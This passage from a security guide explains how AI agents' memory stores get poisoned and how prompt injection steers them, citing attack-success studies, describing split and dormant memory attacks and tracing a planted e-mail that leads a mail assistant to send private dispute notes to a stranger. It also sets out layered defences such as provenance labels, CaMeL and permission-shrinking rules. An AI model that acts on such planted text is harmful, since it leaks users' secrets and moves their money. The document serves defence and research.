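Many defences check each new memory for signs of harm but do not limit what it may authorise. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, tested such filters on ten models with 1,227 attacks at three levels of difficulty. At the simplest level, one memory contains the whole false claim. At the next, the attacker splits the claim across several harmless-looking memories. For example, one might state that the hosting company has two accounts, another that the newer account avoids a fee, and a third that account's number. At the hardest level, a memory has no effect until a particular task comes up, such as the month-end report.

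The table shows how often the agent later gave the response the attacker wanted:

| Defence | Single memory | Split across several | Dormant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Ranking memories by the reliability of their source | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Consistency check before writing | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Language model that judges each write | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
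| Combined defence | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

The consistency check nearly eliminated the simplest attacks. It cut the success rate of the others by more than half, but more than a fifth of them still worked. Accuracy on clean tasks barely changed, so such a filter is worth having. Its weakness is that it judges each memory when the agent writes it, while the harm appears only when the agent later combines several memories or meets the trigger.

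Ranking by source made little difference to dormant attacks. A low-ranked memory can still be the best match when its trigger comes up, and the agent may then act on it. A limit on authority, which Gao and colleagues didn't test, should work better against both kinds of attack, because all fragments of the split message keep their "outside" label, and so does anything the agent concludes from them.

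### The cost of provenance checks

Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, measured how much this kind of defence interferes with an agent's work. Six models each acted as a back-office assistant, paying invoices and sending reports over 60 simulated sessions. Some supplier details came from the user and others from outside documents, 30 of which contained planted text. Motwani repeated the test five times with different data.

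Each model worked without a defence, with trust labels that it could see but was free to ignore, and with labels that the system enforced. Under enforcement, the system asked a simulated user to confirm untrusted values. This user approved every correct value and one in ten planted ones. To measure the cost, Motwani ran the sessions again without planted text and counted the requests that each model completed correctly without involving the user:

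| Model | Attacks that succeeded: no defence / labels shown / enforced | Requests completed unaided: no defence / labels shown / enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% / 67% / 5% | 100% / 93% / 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% / 0% / 0% | 100% / 75% / 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% / 1% / 0% | 95% / 82% / 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% / 15% / 0% | 98% / 90% / 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% / 0% / 0% | 100% / 70% / 86% |
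| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% / 1% / 0% | 89% / 75% / 86% |

Labels alone were enough for four of the models, but they had almost no effect on Llama. When a request required action and Llama had only untrusted memories for it, the model used an untrusted memory in 347 of 349 cases. As with tool permissions, the firm should therefore enforce the labels instead of relying on the model to follow them.

All six models ended at 86% because of how Motwani built the test. It had 105 requests and 15 legitimate outside facts, and the user had to confirm each fact the first time the agent needed it for an action. After that, the system treated the fact as the user's own. The number of confirmations therefore depends on how many outside facts an agent relies on. Ben would have to confirm a supplier's new account once, but not for every invoice.

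Surprisingly, the cautious models completed fewer requests without label enforcement than with it. Without enforcement, the system merged the user's answers with untrusted memories on the same topic. This made the merged entry untrusted, so the model asked the same question again. With enforcement, the system kept them separate.

When the simulated user approved half of the planted values, attack success rose to 15% for Llama and 4% for Terra but stayed below 1% for the other models, which rarely or never proposed an untrusted value. Motwani's planted texts were simple and didn't adapt to the defence. In addition, the simulated user always had the right answer, while a real user might read the account number back from the stranger's e-mail.

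### Removing a poisoned memory

If the false account got into the memory server before the firm had a write gate, revoking the mail assistant's token stops the assistant but doesn't remove the memory. Other agents can still read it.

Deleting that one memory may not be enough either. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted text in a single tool result and then had an agent continue with ordinary tasks, using five memory systems. With text optimised for each system, the attack affected at least one later task in 30% to 71% of the main runs. In 37% to 63% of the tasks where a search returned the planted text, at least one of the memories containing it was a copy or a rewritten entry from a later session. Deleting only the original would have left these in place.

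Agents do not reliably repair their own poisoned memory. Chen and colleagues poisoned 24 combinations of agent program, memory system and model, with 310 cases for each. The malicious content stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases and led to the intended harm in 50.3%. They then asked the agent to repair its memory, without telling it which entry was bad. It removed or neutralised the malicious content in 86.3% of the poisoned cases, but in only 56.1% without losing any of the good memories it was supposed to keep.

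No memory system was consistently better than the others. A-MEM had both the best result, 93% with OpenClaw and GPT-5.5, and the worst, 21% with HERMES and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

A firm that knows which e-mail was false can remove the resulting memories more reliably if its server recorded their sources. When Motwani withdrew every planted document at the end of each run, none of the stored planted items remained if sources had been recorded, compared with 67% to 93% otherwise, depending on the model. The source labels covered whole sessions, so many legitimate memories may have disappeared too, but Motwani didn't count them.

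*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) sets out a more selective repair, which the firm could follow:

1. Map which memories and actions came from which earlier ones.
2. Trace everything that depends on the false account.
3. Keep any item that a trusted source supports independently, such as a due date that also appears on a genuine invoice.
4. Plan what to withdraw and what to correct.
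5. Redo the affected work, such as the summaries, and keep the withdrawn memories in quarantine as evidence.

The third step prevents a lot of unnecessary work. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) tested a method that left about 45% of the derived memories unchanged and still repaired at least 97% of the wrong ones.

Poison is harder to remove when it is mixed with true information. *memorywire* (2026) reports a test with false instructions inside otherwise true memories from trusted sources. No automatic method short of wiping the store removed any of the instructions, because deleting them would also have deleted the true facts. The tool quarantines such memories for a person to edit.

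The false account can also come back after the repair. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) describes agents that act on a revoked memory and then record their decision as a new memory. A filter that hides revoked memories misses the new memory because nobody has revoked it. The firm should also check what its agents wrote after they read the false account, including notes about payments they made.

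Few memory systems support any of this. Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works and found that only 27 included a way to roll back changes. None of those works reported how well recovery succeeded after an attack. Even a complete repair covers only the memory store, so if the firm has already paid the stranger, Ben has to ask the bank to recall the money.

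## Combining access control with prompt-injection defences

Prompt-injection defences make it less likely that planted text steers an agent. Access control limits what a steered agent can reach.

### Why a firm needs both

Suppose, hypothetically, that each planted e-mail has a 1% chance of steering Ben's mail assistant, and that the attempts are independent. If a stranger sends 200 e-mails, the chance that at least one works is:

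```
1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87, or 87%
```

Sending 200 e-mails costs almost nothing, so even a very good injection defence can fail against a patient attacker. Narrow permissions reduce the damage each time it does. The table shows the expected loss from the 200 e-mails, again with invented numbers:

| Chance that an e-mail steers the assistant | Broad access ($10,000 lost each time) | Narrow access ($100 lost each time) |
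|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |
| 1% | $20,000 | $200 |

The firm repeatedly loses $100 if it relies only on narrow access, and it expects two expensive failures if it relies only on a good injection defence.

### Repeated attempts are not independent

Real attempts don't behave like separate rolls of a die. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, reports tests with Shade, an automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against newer ones. The third column below shows how many scenarios it would have broken if every attempt had had the same independent chance of success:

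| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken if independent | Scenarios actually broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 40 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 40 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 18 of 40 | 7 of 40 |

The successes were concentrated in some scenarios, while others withstood all 200 attempts. An older result shows the same pattern. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack worked 4.7% of the time, and at least one of 100 attempts worked 63% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been 99%. The 87% in the example is therefore probably too high for one fixed kind of e-mail.

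But attackers also learn, so their later attempts are better. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker built from 16 agents that share notes and copy each other's best attempts. In one test, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted all 150 attempts in 35% of scenarios when the swarm started with no saved ideas. That fell to 5% when the swarm could save what had worked and reuse it on later scenarios. An attacker who has practised on other firms may therefore need far fewer than 200 e-mails to succeed with Ben.

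### Layers are not independent either

Suppose a detector catches 80% of planted e-mails and the model resists 90%. If the two fail independently, 2% get through (0.2 × 0.1). If every e-mail that fools the model also gets past the detector, 10% get through. An e-mail that reads like an ordinary business notice could well get past both.

One safeguard can weaken another. Fable 5.1 has a classifier that looks for cybersecurity misuse and passes suspicious requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In a test with a stronger version of Shade, about 64% of requests went to the older model, and every successful attack was among those requests. The 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself may have been easier to resist, since the classifier had found nothing suspicious in them, but Anthropic attributes most of the model's measured weakness in this test to the hand-over.

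Layers of defence can also depend on the same information. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system for agents with separate controls for identity, incoming text, memory and actions. The paper acknowledges that these controls share records of where text came from, so a wrong label at the start can cause errors in all the later controls. In the firm's case, if the mail assistant's host fails to report that a memory came from an e-mail, every check that uses the memory's source may fail.

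### Training models to resist

Developers can train a model on tasks that contain planted text and reward it for sticking to the user's request. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how OpenAI automated the search for such text. OpenAI trained an attacker model through self-play, against a defending model that also improved, and used it to harden GPT-5.6. The attacker was trained less on attacks spread over several turns, which is a limitation for memory servers, where an attack may take several sessions.

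Kurakin and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, tested how well current models resist an attacker that adapts. Each of their 100 scenarios gives the model a user's task and some unrelated tools. In one, the model books a tutoring session, and the planted text in the booking result tries to make it record someone's blood pressure. An attack counts as a success only if the model immediately calls the right tool with almost exactly the right inputs. The table shows the share of scenarios that each model resisted when the attacker used the strongest model, Gemini 4 Argon:

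| Target model | Resisted 150 attempts | Resisted up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 1% | 1% |

The last three are open-weight models, which a firm can run on its own machines. A firm that chose one to keep its mail private would have to rely much more on its other controls.

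The results also depended on the attacker's model. When the swarm ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash, Argon resisted every scenario for 150 attempts. These rates don't directly predict how often real thefts would succeed. The planted goals were harmless, so models had no reason to refuse them as dangerous, and the researchers had switched off Google's defences outside the model. The swarm also received a score after each attempt, while a stranger who e-mails Ben may never learn how close an attempt came.

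Dziemian (2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and every model failed at least once. Models look much safer in tests with saved attacks. On a benchmark that Gray Swan built from attacks in its competitions, single attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 1% of the time. But Shade succeeded in 31 of 40 test scenarios, which it had trained on.

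Scores also go out of date when attackers improve. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had withstood all 200 attack attempts in a coding test. By September, a stronger version of the Shade attacker succeeded in 90.93% of its attempts on the newer Opus 5, up from 2.68% for the earlier version on the same scenarios. The firm should therefore treat a published rate as applying only to the attacker used in the test.

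### Detectors on inputs and outputs

An input detector examines text before the model acts on it. An output detector examines the tool call that the model proposes. Anthropic uses both in Claude Code's auto mode: probes inspect tool results for planted instructions, and a classifier blocks dangerous calls. The results for Fable 5.1 were:

| Test | Successful attempts: without / with detectors | Scenarios broken: without / with detectors |
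|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier Shade | 9.26% / 2.05% | 31 / 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 56.87% / 12.80% | 38 / 36 of 40 |
| Controlling a computer's screen | 0.07% / 0.07% | 2 / 2 of 14 |
| Using a web browser | 2.64% / 0% | 10 / 0 of 110 |

The first three tests used only the input probes. In coding, the probes stopped more than three-quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but the stronger Shade still broke nearly all the scenarios because it had 200 attempts at each. The perfect browser result, which used both kinds of detector, is weaker evidence than it looks because the attacks came from earlier tests on Claude Opus 4.7, didn't adapt to the detectors, and were limited to ten attempts per scenario.

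Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that planted text can also fool a detector that uses a language model. They cite Nasr and colleagues (2025), who let attackers adapt to twelve published defences and found that attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The MPBench tests also showed that detectors often miss false facts that contain no instruction.

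### Separating the plan from untrusted text

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. Suppose Ben asks his assistant to send Carla, the accountant, the total on the latest hosting invoice:

1. A planning model sees only Ben's request. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the total and sends it to Carla.
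2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns the total.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from and who may see it.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks those records against the firm's rules.

Planted text in the invoice could make the second model return a false total, but it couldn't add a step that sends Carla's reply to a stranger. PerMIT uses a similar idea in its handles, which let an agent plan with a memory it can't read.

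According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test of tool-using agents, compared with 84% without the defence. No attack covered by CaMeL's threat model succeeded. The defence used almost three times as many tokens, and a firm would have to rebuild its agent around it.

The separation fails when the user wants the agent to act on what an outsider has written. If Ben says "deal with this customer's request", the planning model can't write a plan without knowing what the request is. CaMeL can ask Ben to approve the resulting action, but then the firm depends on his attention again. CaMeL also doesn't try to prevent a false summary that leads Ben himself to make a mistake.

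Its creators demonstrated two ways to leak information despite the checks. In one, the attacker causes an error that depends on a private value, so whether the program stops or continues reveals something about the value, even though the program never sends it.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and carries them over to anything made from it. FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses one label for trust and another for secrecy. As in the firm's write gate, anything made from several pieces of data gets the lowest trust among them. It also gets the highest secrecy:

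| Data | Trust | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's e-mail | Outside | Public |
| Ben's lowest acceptable settlement | User | Ben only |
| A draft reply based on both | Outside | Ben only |

Ordinary software then checks the labels before each tool call. It could refuse to send the draft to the stranger because the draft may contain Ben's figure. It could also refuse to use the draft to authorise a payment because a stranger influenced it.

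Trust and secrecy labels tend to spread through a conversation. If one web page makes a whole long conversation untrusted, and one private e-mail makes it all secret, the agent can do very little with what it learns. AgentKernel's design therefore labels each memory separately. It divides the conversation by source, extracts possible memories and works out which parts of the conversation support each one. If a user mentions that they like short replies, that preference can stay trusted and public even though the assistant read a web page and a private e-mail in the same session.

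This saves more useful memories but makes the labels less certain. Zou and colleagues warn that an attacker can write text that blurs the boundary between sources, so that a stranger's claim appears to come from Ben. Missing labels are another danger. Narisetty and colleagues say that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted, whereas the firm's write gate gives a memory without sources the lowest trust.

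### Testing rules outside the model

CaMeL and FIDES enforce their rules in ordinary software, which doesn't follow instructions planted in text. That is a good reason to expect them to hold up better than detectors, but Narisetty and colleagues found no standard independent test of such systems against attackers who adapt. They ran a small test of this kind on Progent, which checks the tool name and inputs of each call and can run as a proxy.

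On a sample of AgentDojo tasks, attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. The researchers then wrote an attack aimed at Progent's weakest part, a language model that can widen the rules during a task. The attack presented the harmful action as a routine step the user had already approved, and it succeeded 2.6% of the time.

This approach reduced the share of tasks the agent completed while under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many language model calls. The agent ran on the small model Qwen 2.5 7B, and the researchers tried only one adaptive attack, which may simply have been less persuasive to the agent. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which is building security tools on this approach.

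The results also varied by task. Without a defence, 58.3% of attacks worked in the Slack tasks, 19% in the banking tasks and none in the office tasks. In the office example the researchers examined, the user asked only for a summary and the agent gave one. A mail assistant that sends messages may be easier to steer than one that only reads them.

### Permissions that shrink after reading outside text

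The firm can combine the two kinds of defence by making an agent's permissions depend on what it has read. Narisetty and colleagues trace this idea to a security model that Biba published in 1977, in which a program that reads less trustworthy data drops to that data's level and can no longer change anything above it. For the firm's agents, the rule could be:

```
when a task starts with an empty context:
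    exposed = false

before each call:
    if exposed:
        new memories:      quarantine
        private memories:  refuse to read
        outgoing messages
        and payments:      ask the user, or refuse
                           if nobody is present

after each result:
    if it contains outside text,
    or a memory with "outside" trust:
        exposed = true
```

The rule doesn't need to detect an attack, because a harmless customer e-mail sets `exposed` just as a malicious one does. Blocking private reads prevents a manipulated agent from looking up secrets, and restricting outgoing messages protects any secrets it has already read. The last condition carries the restrictions into later sessions, because a memory based on an e-mail keeps the e-mail's "outside" label.

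Only the host should reset `exposed`, and only by starting a new context. The model shouldn't decide when to reset it, because an e-mail could tell the model to report that the e-mail was harmless. The new context shouldn't include a summary of the old one, since the summary can contain the planted text.

This design suits the coding assistant, which rarely needs to read strangers' text, better than the mail assistant, which reads it all day. The mail assistant could no longer look up Ben's dispute notes while answering the customer concerned, and every useful fact from a supplier would be held in quarantine. The firm could relax the rule by letting the write gate admit harmless-looking facts for information only, but some attacks would then get through.

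The firm can also split the mail assistant's work between two sessions. The first session reads the e-mail and fills in a form with fixed fields, such as an invoice number and a due date. The second starts with an empty context and receives only the form. The form should have no free-text field, because free text could carry instructions. The firm still has to check any account number in the form.

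### How a proxy can know what the model has read

To enforce these restrictions, the proxy or the memory server has to determine whether the agent's context contains outside text, but MCP requests don't include the context. The protocol also no longer has sessions to group the calls, and hosts never used sessions consistently.

A proxy can record what it has sent to each agent, but the agent may also receive information that doesn't pass through the proxy. The NSA notes that servers with no direct connection can still receive each other's information through the client. If Ben's assistant reads mail through a local server, the memory server's proxy never handles the e-mail. Ben can also bypass the proxy by pasting a stranger's text into the conversation.

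The firm has three ways to set `exposed`:

| Basis for the decision | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The results that the proxy has forwarded | The host doesn't have to report anything | The proxy misses pasted text, local files and servers that bypass it |
| A signed flag from the host | The host assembles the context, so it can report everything in it | A faulty or compromised host can send the wrong flag |
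| A fixed assumption for each agent | It works without any record | An agent marked as exposed loses access even in tasks without outside text |

The first two also need a way to tell one task from another. The firm could issue a short-lived access token for each task and have the host request a new one whenever it starts an empty context. A state handle would be a poor choice because the model passes it as an input. Planted text could lead the model to omit it, and the next call would look like the start of a new task.

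The safest arrangement is to restrict the agent if either the proxy's record or the host's flag shows outside text, and to treat the mail assistant as always exposed to such text. The firm should accept flags only from hosts it controls.

Even a complete record of tool calls can't show whether an e-mail caused a particular call. Narisetty and colleagues point out that a layer with access only to tool traffic can't trace how the model turned untrusted text into a tool input. The proxy therefore has to restrict the whole task, including calls unrelated to the e-mail.

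### Memory as evidence

The memory vendor Zep makes a similar distinction in its *Memory security best practices*, which states that "Memory is evidence for a decision" and that a memory never gives an agent permission to act. If the memory server returns "Ben has approved payments to this supplier", the agent may use that to find the supplier's file, but the payment system must check for Ben's actual approval.

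Zep first advises hosts to keep recalled memories out of the developer's instructions, because language models give those instructions the most authority. It recommends returning memories as the result of a search, or placing them in an ordinary user message if the host has to load them in advance. Voice assistants often load memories in advance this way because an extra tool call causes a noticeable pause.

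A model can still follow an instruction in a memory that is correctly placed and has labels or markers around its text, just as some models in Uppala's tests called tools forbidden in their prompts. The application therefore has to authorise each action itself, based on the current user, that user's permissions and the state of its own systems. It should take sensitive values from an authoritative record. For a payment to the hosting company, it would read the account number from the firm's supplier register and ignore any number in memory.

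Zep's access policies govern only its own memory service, so they don't cover this last check on the application's other tools. The application can use Zep's source labels for the check, for example by rejecting an e-mail recipient that came from an outside source. But Zep carries labels over to derived facts only if the application adds the text in a particular way. Labels on ordinary conversation messages don't carry over, so a firm that stores conversations should check what happens to their labels.

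### One planted e-mail, from inbox to attempted theft

Suppose a stranger wants Ben's notes on the customer dispute and writes to him as Carla. The e-mail gives a new address for the month-end report and asks for a note on any open disputes. Without the defences described so far, the attack could go as follows:

1. On Monday, the mail assistant reads the e-mail and stores the address and the request.
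2. That night, the summariser includes both in a note on month-end tasks.
3. Two weeks later, Ben asks the assistant to send Carla the report.
4. The assistant searches the memory server, which returns the note along with Ben's private memories of the dispute.
5. The assistant writes the report, adds the dispute and sends it to the stranger.

The table follows the attack through the firm's controls. In each row, the earlier controls have failed to stop it:

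| Control | What it stops | What it misses | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy and access token | The stranger's own calls to the memory server | Calls by the real mail assistant | Log-ins and a short delay |
| Detector on incoming mail | Openly suspicious instructions | A polite note about a new address | Some genuine mail gets held up |
| Trained resistance | Some attempts to make the assistant obey the e-mail | Storing the address as a useful fact | The assistant may ignore a genuine request |
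| Tool permissions | Overwriting Carla's saved address | Adding a second address | Ben has to make corrections himself |
| Quarantine | Use of the memory until Ben releases it | A release that Ben approves without checking | Genuine changes wait for Ben |
| Permitted readers | Use of Ana's salary notes in the report | Use of Ben's own dispute notes | Some summaries have fewer readers |
| Restrictions on an exposed agent | Sending the report without Ben's approval | Approval out of habit | Ben has to approve more messages |
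| Address taken from the firm's contact list | Sending the report to an address that isn't on the list | A false address that someone has added to the list | New contacts need to be registered first |

Quarantine is the first control that doesn't depend on recognising the e-mail as an attack. Suppose Ben releases the memory from quarantine with a dozen others but doesn't confirm the address. The summariser can now use the memory, and the note it writes keeps the "outside" label. When the assistant finds the note two weeks later, the label sets `exposed`, so the host holds the report and asks Ben. The request should show Carla's usual address beside the new one and list the dispute notes among the contents.

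If the host hadn't reported the e-mail as a source on Monday and the server had wrongly stored the memory as trusted, quarantine and the later restriction would both have failed. The contact list would still have blocked the message, because that check doesn't use the memory's label. So the firm should base at least one control on information that the mail assistant can't change.

If the contact list also had the false address and Ben approved the message, the stranger would get the report and the dispute notes. The assistant still couldn't include Ana's salary notes, because Ben isn't permitted to read them, or the firm's code, because the assistant has no credential for the repository.
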